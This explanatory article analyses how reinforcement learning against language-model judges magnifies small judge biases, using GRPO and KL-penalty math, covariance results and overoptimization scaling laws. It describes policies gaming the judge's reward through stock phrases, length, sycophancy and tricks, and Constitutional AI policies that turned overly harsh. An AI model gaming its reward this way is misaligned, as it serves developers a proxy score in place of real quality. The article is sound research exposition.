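# How optimization against an AI judge magnifies its small biases into dominant policy traits

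## Language-model judges as a source of reward

A large language model first learns to predict text from a huge corpus, and its developers then train it further to give useful answers. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. For a mathematics problem, the reward can come from comparing the final number with an answer key. Tasks such as writing a summary or giving medical advice have no answer key, so developers often take the reward from a second language model, the judge, which grades each answer.

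Good language-model judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, yet models trained on rewards from these judges can pick up habits that nobody wanted. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists stock phrases such as "Certainly!", empty hedging, and long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful. For *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google trained models to summarize forum posts, some using AI feedback and others using human feedback. Both kinds of model often ended their summaries with stray periods and spaces, which the researchers removed before showing the summaries to human raters.

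### One training step

The model in training is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here an action is a whole response. Given a forum post to summarize, the policy assigns a probability to each possible summary, so eight samples from it will usually be eight different texts.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran a typical version of the loop. They took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, sampled eight responses to each prompt, and had a judge grade each response from 0 to 9. Instead of using the single digit, they weighted all ten digits by the probability the judge gave to each and took the average, so that a response might earn 6.3 and not just 6. Then came the update, by an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization),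 which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO turns each score into an "advantage":

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four responses to one prompt score 5, 5, 6 and 8. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.22. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −0.82, −0.82, 0 and +1.63. The update makes the last response more likely and the first two less likely, and a clipping rule keeps each change small. The updated policy then generates the next batch of responses. Liu and colleagues repeated this for up to 1,200 steps.

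The advantages depend only on how scores differ within the group. Scores of 6.0, 6.0, 6.1 and 6.3 give exactly the same four advantages as the scores above, because dividing by the spread scales small gaps up to the size of large ones. So when the responses are about equally good, a slight and possibly irrelevant preference of the judge can determine which ones the update favors. The advantage also applies equally to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the response, so if the winning summary had better facts and more bold type, the update reinforces both.

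### Drift, and what holds it back

The reference policy is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning: in the experiment above, the untouched Llama. The usual measure of how far training has moved the policy from it is the KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ], over responses y drawn from π

Here x is the prompt, π the trained policy and π_ref the reference policy. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the reference policy opens 10% of its responses with "Certainly!" and the trained policy opens 90% that way, this habit adds about 1.76 to the divergence, using natural logarithms.

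Many training runs charge the policy for this drift. They maximize

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β is the weight of the KL penalty. A large β keeps the policy close to where it started, and a small one leaves it freer to chase reward; the objective has an exact solution, in which the reward acts through an exponential. *DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04 and Lee and colleagues used 0.05. Liu and colleagues set it to zero, because they saw no gain from the penalty. In a run like theirs nothing in the objective itself pulls the policy back.

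Best-of-N sampling is a milder way to use a judge, and it doesn't change the model's weights. The system draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. For example, it might draft sixteen headlines and return the one the judge scores highest. Lambert notes that this moves the output a much shorter KL distance than reinforcement learning does.

In all these methods, the judge's score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the quality that developers want. To check whether the proxy still tracks quality, researchers grade the same responses with a better and more expensive measure, called the gold standard. If a judge gives a summary 8 out of 10, that score is the proxy reward, and the opinions of people who read the summary can serve as the gold standard. Often, though, the gold standard is also a model or a group of models. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model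 from OpenAI. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a panel of three frontier models, which they describe as a stronger reference and not as ground truth. A high score from such a gold standard shows that other models rate the policy's responses well, which doesn't guarantee that the responses are good.

### Why people and fixed rules gave way

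People are the obvious graders, and reinforcement learning from human feedback originally relied on them, but human grading is slow and expensive at the scale of training. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained on about 20,000 medical prompts with 16 responses to each, which makes 320,000 responses to grade in one pass through the data. Each response is generated during the training step that needs its grade, so training would have to pause while people graded. Lambert puts the cost of a preference label in 2026 at a dollar or more from a person and less than a cent from a strong model. At those rates, one pass would cost at least $320,000 with human graders and under $3,200 with a judge. The gap was already wide in 2023, when Lee and colleagues estimated $0.67 per human label and $0.06 per model label.

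Fixed rules are cheaper still, and developers use them where they can. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses an automatic check that gives the policy 1 if the final answer matches the key or the program passes its tests, and 0 if not. This works for much of mathematics and coding, but not for open-ended requests. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, which gave "LLM-as-a-judge" its name, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) argued that a rule-based program for grading open-ended answers would be extremely hard to write, and that older metrics based on similarity to a reference text don't work on them either. Even where a key exists, checking the answer against it doesn't assess the reasoning behind it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes training runs that add a judge's marks to the automatic check for this reason.

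AI judges spread partly because the models trained with them performed well. In the Google experiment, people preferred summaries from the AI-feedback policy to those from the starting model 71% of the time, against 73% for the human-feedback policy. When they compared the two policies directly, they split evenly. Both policies wrote longer summaries than the starting model, and a statistical correction for length lowered the figures to 59% and 61%. The AI labels still did about as well as the human ones, at a tenth of the cost.

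### Labelling pairs, scoring responses, marking rubrics

A judge can enter training in three ways, and its errors reach the policy by a different route in each.

A language-model judge can label which of two responses is better. According to Lambert, this began at scale with Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. Lee and colleagues gave the judge a post and two summaries, then recorded the probabilities it assigned to answering "1" and "2", say 0.6 and 0.4. They ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because judges tend to favor a position. A reward model then learns from these labels to give any single response a numerical score, which serves as the reward in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes the switch from human to model labels as replacing the probability that a person prefers the first response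 with the probability that a model does. It names the effect of the model's bias on later learning as a key question.

In this arrangement, the judge doesn't evaluate anything the policy writes later. The reward model learned from the starting policy's responses, and as training proceeds, it has to score text that resembles them less and less. Lee and colleagues call such a reward model "stale". One remedy is to keep retraining it on fresh responses, as *DeepSeekMath* did in some of its runs, but this takes time.

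In direct scoring, the judge replaces the separate reward model and grades each new response during training, as in Liu and colleagues' loop. A judge that gives its verdict as text, such as a YES or NO that the training code converts to 1 or 0, is also called a generative reward model. Lee and colleagues had a judge score summaries directly on a scale from 1 to 10. People preferred the resulting policy's summaries 60% of the time over those of a policy whose reward model had learned from a judge of the same size. Direct scoring avoids the problem of a reward model becoming outdated as the policy changes, but it trains the policy directly against the judge, including the judge's errors.

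The judge can also mark a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for the prompt. For each criterion it decides only whether the response meets it. Gunjal and colleagues compute the reward as

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j and cⱼ is 1 if the judge marks it met and 0 if not. They give an essential criterion a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. A response that meets the essential and the optional criterion but misses the important one earns 1.3 / 2.0, or 0.65. With a single criterion, "matches the known answer", the formula reduces to the verifiable reward of mathematics and coding. In another variant, the judge reads the whole rubric and then gives one overall score.

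Rubrics narrow the judge's discretion without removing it. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition. One criterion requires exactly five artifacts, which a judge can check by counting. Another requires "informative and engaging language", which leaves the judge nearly as much discretion as scoring without a rubric.

### What an agreement rate measures

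People usually justify trusting a judge by its agreement with human raters. Zheng and colleagues define agreement as the probability that a randomly chosen judge and a randomly chosen person give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. They collected answers from six chatbots to 80 two-part questions and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, pick the better answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters 85% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other 81% of the time, where chance would be 50%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Lee and colleagues report 78% agreement for their best judge on summaries, compared with an earlier estimate of 73–77% between people, but they tested the judge only on pairs where the human rater had been confident.

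These averages depend heavily on what the judge compares. Zheng and colleagues found that agreement ranged from 70% when two chatbots were close in quality to nearly 100% when they were far apart. Agreement during training is probably nearer the low end, since all the responses in a GRPO group come from the same policy.

An agreement rate also doesn't show the direction of the errors. Mahmoud and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and popular judge, with their panel on rubrics for science questions. It agreed with the panel on 76% of the criteria, credited a criterion the panel rejected in 20% of cases, and made the opposite mistake in only 4%. About four in five of its errors were therefore too lenient, and a policy can gain reward from this leniency if it learns what triggers it.

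The most important limitation for training is that the test set is fixed. Mahmoud and colleagues measured those rates on responses from the policy before training, a natural choice, but the rates cover only those responses. Imagine a judge that is right about 90% of ordinary responses but wrong about every response that ends with a claim to be accurate. If 2% of the test responses end that way, the judge is right 88% of the time. If training raises the share to 90%, the same judge is right 9% of the time. Its weights haven't changed, but the policy now mostly produces the kind of response it gets wrong.

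Some evidence suggests that accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to training results. Lee and colleagues fitted two reward models to labels from two judge prompts. The reward model that better matched held-out human preferences, at 77.9% against 74.2%, produced the worse policy, and people preferred the other policy's summaries 59% of the time. This comparison covers only two policies, but Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with more judges. They found that judges' scores on a fixed test set did not accurately reflect how the judges performed in training.

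A judge can also agree with humans often and still have a severe bias. When Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 as judges, the two matched human votes 83% and 84% of the time, excluding ties. The researchers also took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded copy in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each rated the padded answer above the original in 91% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 9%. Few ordinary answers repeat their own lists, so a flaw like this has little effect on the agreement rate, but a policy that samples eight responses to every prompt for a thousand steps has many chances to produce an answer that exploits it. Most biases in current judges are far weaker, and it is harder to explain why training would amplify a slight preference instead of leaving it slight.

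## Why a small, consistent preference grows under training

The growth follows from the training objective itself, whatever the model and whatever the judge. When a run maximizes average reward minus β times the KL divergence, one policy does better than every other:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

Here r(x,y) is the judge's score for response y to prompt x, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. So the optimum takes each response's probability under the reference policy and multiplies it by an exponential of its reward. The proof is short. For any policy π,

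average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second term is smallest when π equals π*, because a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

An exponential turns differences in reward into ratios of probability. Sort all possible responses to a prompt by whether they have some surface feature, such as opening with "Certainly!". Suppose that the judge adds a bonus δ for the feature and that the two groups are otherwise alike in quality. The quality terms then cancel, which leaves

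odds after training = odds before training × exp(δ/β)

where the odds are the share of responses with the feature divided by the share without it. The bonus sits in the exponent and β, usually a small number, sits underneath it.

### From 55–45 to nearly always

If a feature adds 0.2 to the reward a judge gives a response, the judge will pick the response with that feature over an equally good one about 55% of the time. This follows from the Bradley–Terry model, the standard formula for converting rewards into choices, which gives the probability of preferring one response to another as 1 / (1 + exp(−difference in reward)). A researcher who tested the judge on 100 such pairs could hardly distinguish this preference from chance.

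If 10% of the reference policy's answers have the feature, the odds start at 1 to 9. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies those odds by exp(2), about 7.4, which raises the share to 45%. Halving β squares the multiplier.

The same arithmetic applies to a harmful feature. Suppose it lowers an answer's true quality by 0.1 while the judge adds 0.3 for it. The reward still rises by 0.2, so the feature spreads exactly as before, but now every answer that acquires it gets worse. The last two columns of the table show this case for answers that are otherwise equally good.

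| β | Multiplier on the odds | Share of answers with the feature | Change in average proxy reward | Change in average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 45% | +0.070 | −0.035 |
| 0.05 | 55 | 86% | +0.152 | −0.076 |
| 0.02 | 22,026 | over 99.9% | +0.180 | −0.090 |

In a real run the policy would also be finding better answers, and these gains could hide the loss for a while.

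The KL penalty for a single habit is small, so it may not stop the habit from taking over. Moving a feature from 10% of answers to all of them adds at most log(10), or about 2.3, to the divergence. At β = 0.05, this lowers the training objective by at most 0.115, while the bonus raises it by 0.18.

Whether a given β is small depends on the scale of the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. Two judges that rank every pair of answers identically can therefore produce different policies if one spreads its scores more widely. In a GRPO run on a small Llama model with a learned reward model, they set β to 0.02. The bottom row of the table is therefore within the range used in practice, though the comparison is loose because GRPO rescales rewards before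 using them.

### The covariance rule

Many surface features, length among them, come in degrees, and answers that have a feature often differ in quality from answers that don't. A more general result handles both complications. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that for any bounded feature g,

average of g under π* − average of g under π_ref = Cov( g, exp(r/β) ) / Z(x)

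The covariance, taken over the reference policy's responses, is positive when responses with a high g also tend to have a high exponential weight. When optimization pressure is weak (large β), the right-hand side is approximately Cov(g, r)/β. For a feature that is either present or absent, the direction of the change then depends only on whether responses with the feature or responses without it have the higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues derived the result for sycophancy, where g marks answers that endorse a user's false belief, but nothing in the proof is specific to sycophancy.

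The approximation becomes exact if one continuously recomputes the covariance at the optimum as β falls. The average of g then changes with 1/β at a rate equal to the current covariance between g and the reward. For a yes-or-no feature with bonus δ and share p, that rate is δ × p(1 − p). It is 0.09δ at a share of 10%, rises to 0.25δ at 50%, and falls back toward zero as the feature becomes universal. The share therefore follows an S-shaped curve, and a straight line from the reference policy underestimates its growth. In the example above, the line predicts a share of 28% at β = 0.1, but the exact share is 45%.

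The rule also applies to features that vary by degree, such as length. Suppose the lengths of the reference policy's answers follow a bell curve with a mean of 300 words and a standard deviation of 100, and the judge adds 0.05 to the reward for every extra 100 words. With a bias this small, the judge would prefer the longer of two otherwise equal answers 100 words apart only about 51 times in 100. The covariance of length with reward is 0.0005 per word times the variance of 10,000, or 5. Dividing this by β gives the shift in average length, which is 100 words at β = 0.05 and 250 words at β = 0.02.

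A feature can also covary with the reward when the judge has no preference for it at all, because it tends to occur in answers that are good for other reasons. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this hitchhiking. They show that for any single training update, whether or not the policy is near its optimum,

change in the average of g = Cov( ω, g )

where ω is a response's probability after the update divided by its probability before. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait from one generation to the next. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each, the researchers gave rewards for quality alone. A trait that they had correlated with quality became more common, and a trait with a negative correlation became rarer.

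Their test on a real language model used the very small Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Each prompt contained a multiple-choice arithmetic problem and a hint that another person had suggested one of the options. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, and the hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. The researchers measured how much incorrect hints swayed the model on a fixed set of 512 problems. Over 100 updates, the running sum of the covariances closely followed the measured change. Since the equation is an identity, this agreement mainly confirms that its terms can be estimated from samples. The equation doesn't forecast the change, because ω is unknown until after the update.

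Published evidence points to a slight, consistent bias in people's preferences. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports a finding by Zhang and colleagues (2025) that annotators tend to favor responses that a base model (one that has had only its initial training on text) rates as more probable, even among responses matched for correctness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this "typicality bias" as a preference for familiar text over novel text and says it causes the loss of variety that often follows preference training.

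The formula for the optimum shows how this could happen. Suppose the reward includes 0.05 times the logarithm of a response's probability under the reference policy. At β = 0.05, the exponential multiplies the reference probability by itself, so the optimal policy is proportional to its square. A joke that was three times as likely as another becomes nine times as likely. The evidence for this bias comes from human annotators, but a judge or reward model trained on their choices could well inherit it.

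### Errors that favor no feature

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) write a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. The bias term grows as just described. The effect of the noise depends on whether it changes from one scoring to the next.

Suppose first that the judge's scores are noisy but correct on average, so it might give the same response a 6 on one reading and a 7 on another. A basic policy-gradient update weights each response by its score, so the expected update depends only on the average score and the noise doesn't change it. GRPO differs slightly because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores in a group, which noise increases. If true quality and noise each have a standard deviation of 0.2, the combined standard deviation is 0.28, and a real difference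 in quality has about 71% of the effect it would have without noise. This slows learning but doesn't favor any particular feature.

Chance can also give a policy a strong habit, but that habit varies from run to run, whereas a biased judge pushes every run the same way. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, simulated a policy that chose among three actions, two of them equally well rewarded and equally likely at the start. In small samples, one of the two usually came up more often. Training then made that action more probable, so it came up even more often, and some runs ended with one of the two far more probable than the other. Larger batches and smaller steps reduced the effect.

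A judge can also make the same error every time it reads a given response. Suppose these errors are Gaussian, with a standard deviation σ of 0.1, and are unrelated to whether the response says "Certainly!". The optimal policy does exploit them, by moving probability toward responses the judge overrates. At β = 0.05, the average score ends up σ²/β, or 0.2, above the true quality. But the errors multiply the total weight of responses with the feature and the total weight of those without it by the same factor, exp(σ²/(2β²)), or about 7.4, so the feature stays at 10%. If the errors are also independent of quality, true quality rises as much as it would with a perfect judge, though the policy moves further from the reference model than necessary.

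A policy seldom generates the same long response twice, so it has little chance to learn that the judge overrates one exact text. But a bonus for bold headings recurs across thousands of different texts, which gives the policy many chances to learn it.

Errors shared by all the responses to a prompt do even less harm. They shift every reward by the same amount, which cancels in Z(x), and GRPO removes them when it subtracts the group's mean. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a large open-weight model, describes a judging setup that relies on this. The judge compared each new response with a fixed "anchor" answer to the same prompt. To handle position bias, the developers kept the order of the two the same for every response to a given prompt. The bias then affected all responses in a group equally and cancelled.

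### When the spread of the errors differs

There is one way for errors with an average of zero to promote a feature. Let the judge's errors have a standard deviation of σ₁ on answers with the feature and σ₀ on the rest. The two multipliers no longer match, and the feature's log-odds rise by

(σ₁² − σ₀²) / (2β²)

With σ₁ = 0.10, σ₀ = 0.05 and β = 0.05, the feature's log-odds increase by 1.5, which takes it from 10% of answers to 33%. A direct bonus of 0.075 would have the same effect, yet here the judge has no average preference for the feature. Because an answer's weight is exponential in its score, overrating the answer raises its weight more than underrating it by the same amount lowers it. At this β, an error of +0.1 multiplies the weight by 7.4 and an error of −0.1 multiplies it by 0.14. The average of the two is 3.8, compared with 1 for an accurately scored answer.

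In this example, the covariance with the reward is zero, so the first-order rule predicts no change. Because the effect depends on β², it is small under mild pressure and very large under strong pressure, with a share of 14% at β = 0.1 and over 99.9% at β = 0.02. A judge may well be more erratic on some kinds of answer than on others. Reflection reports, for example, that judges in long-document tasks became less reliable as their input grew longer.

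Rare, extreme errors can even make training favor a feature that the judge penalizes on average. Shapira and colleagues note that a few answers with very high rewards can dominate the exponential average for their group. For example, suppose a feature lowers an answer's reward by 0.05 in 99% of cases and raises it by 0.5 in the other 1%. At β = 0.2 the feature's share falls from 10% to 9%, but at β = 0.05 it rises to 96%. A developer who tested only the judge's average preference, or who ran a cautious first experiment at β = 0.2, would have concluded that the feature was safe.

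With a heavy-tailed error, one whose extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve, the KL penalty fails altogether. Suppose that one response in R² has an error of R or more, however large R is. Then one response in 100 million is overrated by at least 10,000. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, gains at least 100 in average reward for a divergence of about 0.13. If it instead produces responses overrated by at least a million 0.1% of the time, it gains at least 1,000 for a divergence of about 0.02. So there is no optimum, because the proxy reward can rise without limit while the policy stays as close as one likes to the reference model and true quality barely changes. Kwa and colleagues (2024) called this failure "catastrophic Goodhart", after the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.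 The unlimited version is impossible with a judge that can only give marks from 0 to 9, but the form of a reward model with no ceiling on its output does not rule it out.

### GRPO stretches small differences

The calculations so far use the judge's raw scores, but GRPO divides each score's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. If four of eight equally good answers to a prompt get a bonus of 0.02, the mean is 0.01 above the lower score and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are +1 and −1. A bonus of any other size would give the same advantages, and because the answers are otherwise equal, the bonus is the entire training signal. If only one of the eight gets the bonus, its advantage is +2.65 and the others get −0.38.

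Without the division by the group's standard deviation, a bonus of 0.02 at β = 0.04, the value used in *DeepSeekMath*, would raise a feature from 10% of answers to 15%. With it, answers that have the feature score at least two standard deviations above those that don't, in any group that contains both. That gap is at least a hundred times the raw one, so the KL penalty can no longer keep the feature from spreading to practically every answer.

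Equal quality is an extreme case. If true quality within the group has a standard deviation of 0.2, the same bonus is worth only 0.1 standard deviations, and most of the signal reflects quality. If the standard deviation of quality is 0.05, the bonus is worth 0.39 standard deviations. This suggests that bias should matter more late in training, when a policy answers a given prompt about equally well each time, and on prompts that were easy from the start.

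Best-of-N sampling is also insensitive to the size of a bonus, because it uses only the order of the scores. Suppose a model uses the feature in 10% of its answers, and the top-scoring answer is kept from sixteen that are otherwise equally good. The kept answer will have the feature whenever any of the sixteen does, which happens 81% of the time.

Converting the judge's verdict into a reward can also exaggerate differences. Reflection tried using its judge's preference logits, the raw numbers behind a choice between two answers, as the reward. These saturated during training, so a response could earn nearly the maximum reward even if it barely improved on the anchor answer or didn't improve on it at all. Discrete verdicts on a five-level scale worked better.

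### A habit that pays on every prompt

If the judge gives slightly higher scores to answers that end with a confident sentence, the policy earns extra reward for that ending on nearly every prompt, and each reward reinforces the same habit. Learning the right dose of a drug earns reward only on the few prompts that ask about it.

Over many groups, a small bonus also becomes large relative to chance differences in quality. Take the same bonus of 0.02 among answers whose quality has a standard deviation of 0.2. In a single group of eight, split evenly between answers with and without the habit, the bonus is about a seventh of the standard error of the difference between the two halves, so chance swamps it. Over 1,000 such groups, which a training run of ordinary length includes, the random differences largely cancel but the bonus doesn't, and it is about 4.5 standard errors.

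This argument assumes that a habit learned on one prompt carries over to others. *Physics of RL* models that transfer explicitly in a mathematical toy model. The essay divides a policy's behavior into skills local to one training environment and a general pattern that can earn reward in all of them, such as reasoning about how to obtain reward. If the general pattern has an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills, adding environments makes it more likely to prevail over them, even from a low starting probability. The essay describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including that the two kinds of skill are learned separately. The transfer assumption seems fairly safe for a stock phrase or a fondness for bullet points, since either can fit almost any answer.

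Some of Reflection's training tasks required its model to ask a simulated user for missing information. The habit spread to ordinary conversations, where the model asked unnecessary follow-up questions, and the developers had to add reward penalties to suppress them. This shows transfer between tasks rather than a judge's bias, because the questions were useful in the tasks where the model learned to ask them. Researchers have only begun to measure such training pressures directly. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework meant to quantify which pressures make a trait more common.

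### Where the formula overstates the growth

The percentages derived from β describe an optimum, and real training stops before reaching it. How much a feature has grown by then depends on how common it was at the start. In Geodesic's model, the update to an action is proportional to its advantage multiplied by its current probability, so a rare action becomes more common only slowly at first, even if its reward is high.

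Geodesic applied this to a policy that could either do a task honestly, succeeding 80% of the time, or use a trick that always earned full reward. When the trick started out rare, the policy first learned to do the task honestly and switched to the trick only if training continued long enough. Stopping early would have produced a good policy despite the flawed reward. Stopping early matters even more in runs without a KL penalty (β = 0), such as those of Liu and colleagues. The optimum in these runs puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, and the limited number of training steps is a large part of what keeps the policy from reaching it.

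A feature that the reference model never produces cannot grow, because the formula multiplies its reference probability, which is zero. Language models give almost any text some probability, so the practical limit is whether the feature appears during the run. If a feature occurs in one answer in a million and earns a bonus of 0.5, it would appear in more than 99.99% of answers at the optimum for β = 0.02. But each of Soubki and colleagues' runs on arithmetic problems generated 12,800 training responses, and a run of that size would have about a 1.3% chance of producing the feature even once.

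Wang and colleagues may have run into this limit. They added a bonus of 0.5 to a judge's scores for a chosen feature and trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on those scores, using eight combinations of feature and task. The policy did not take up the feature in two of them, which were phrases of blessing in an instruction-following task and a particular output format in a medical task. The researchers suspect that the feature was too rare in those tasks for the policy to find during training, and that it might have found it with much longer training.

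## Overoptimization measured against a model and against people, 2022–2023

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers trained a series of policies against one reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths to vary the amount of optimization. Human raters then compared each policy's summaries with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With stronger optimization, people liked them less even though the reward model predicted further gains, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preferences. The reward model was trained on human comparisons, so this pattern can occur without an AI judge.

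Tracing such a curve in detail takes many human comparisons, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher, so the labels contained no random errors. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs and used the rest to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each small model, with either best-of-N sampling or PPO (proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm), and scored the results with the gold model.

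One of the paper's examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" from ten candidate answers and an answer about a tornado from a hundred. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. With 30,000 candidates, the proxy picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model rated at 0.55, above the sponge's 0.48. So the gold model makes mistakes too, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

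### The two fitted laws

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by d = √KL, the square root of the divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the gold reward:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

Here R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, in units of the gold score's standard deviation. The coefficient a determines the initial gain, and b how fast further optimization erodes it. Both depend on the method and the proxy.

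Setting the derivative to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-N, the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, it is at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gain is b·exp(a/b − 1).

With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gain from best-of-N peaks at 1.25 standard deviations when d = 2.5, or a KL divergence of 6.25. The divergence of best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, so this peak corresponds to keeping the best of about 1,400 candidates. The whole gain is lost at d = 5, but reaching that point would take about 200 billion candidates, so best-of-N is fairly safe in practice.

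Reinforcement learning can go much further. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, its gain peaks at 1.8 at a divergence of about 20 and falls to zero at about 148.

The best-of-N law is better supported than the one for reinforcement learning. The researchers chose its form using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. They chose the reinforcement learning formula because it fitted better than the alternatives they tried, and it can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

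The two methods can't be compared at equal KL, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the initial policy for the same gain. When the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the curves looked similar, though reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher.

### What moved the peak

Larger reward models were less prone to overoptimization. In reinforcement learning, a was about the same for reward models of every size, while b fell as size increased. A small fall in b has a large effect because b is in the denominator of an exponent. In the example above, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a divergence of 20 to 106 and raises the gain at the peak from 1.8 to 3.1.

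More data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons gave no improvement over training once, while training on 8,000 different comparisons gave a clear improvement.

The KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence without raising the gold reward, so its effect on quality resembled stopping the run early. In this setting, a penalized policy followed the same curve of gold reward against divergence as an unpenalized one, but stopped at a smaller divergence. The researchers warn that this result could be sensitive to their training settings. It does fit the formula for the optimal policy, because β penalizes useful and harmful changes alike.

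They also tested policies of two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same.

Retraining the reward model on fresh labels during the run should postpone the decline. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, splitting the run into k rounds adds b·d·log k to the gold reward. In the example with b = 0.4, a single round has lost its entire gain at d = 12.2, but two rounds over the same distance would end with a gain of 3.4. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction from their law but did not test it.

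### Why the curve comes down

Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, both following bell curves. If a response scores c above average on the proxy, its expected true quality is above average by

c × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, true reward rises half as much as proxy reward, so the policy never gets worse as the proxy score rises. The measured curves did fall, so Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has a different distribution or the proxy makes another kind of error.

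They think the main cause is that the policy moves toward responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. Their example is length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model will learn that longer is better without limit, and a policy can then write answers far beyond the length at which this was true. They had seen this in other experiments, where optimized policies wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones. Such errors are systematic because they depend on a property of the response.

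But the setup leaves out the gap between the labels and what people actually want, which may be the most important source of error for AI judges. The gold model wrote the labels and also graded the results, so the curves measure only what is lost when a smaller model learns from it with limited data. If the gold model favors padded answers, its scores will favor them too, and the curves won't show the bias. Gao and colleagues name this gap as the main limitation of their work.

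### Stock reassurance in Constitutional AI

Two months later, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) reported an early sign of overoptimization against AI labels. Humans compared responses for helpfulness, and a language model compared them for harmlessness, choosing the less harmful of two responses based on one of 16 written principles. The researchers trained a reward model on about 135,000 human comparisons and 183,000 AI comparisons, then trained a policy against it.

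Policies trained for too long became overly harsh toward people who asked harmful questions, or added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to such questions. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one policy answered no, explained why, and then added "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Such a sentence can fit almost any reply to a hostile prompt, and it probably makes most of them look a little kinder to a judge asked which response is less harmful.

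The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and used the judge's probabilities as labels instead of its choices alone, and both changes seemed to help. When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and policies trained on them gave more extreme responses. Restricting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% produced better behavior. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 99% preference implies a reward difference of 4.6, and a 60% preference implies a difference of 0.41. The restriction therefore shrinks the largest reward differences at least elevenfold, which at a fixed β has much the same effect as a stronger KL penalty.

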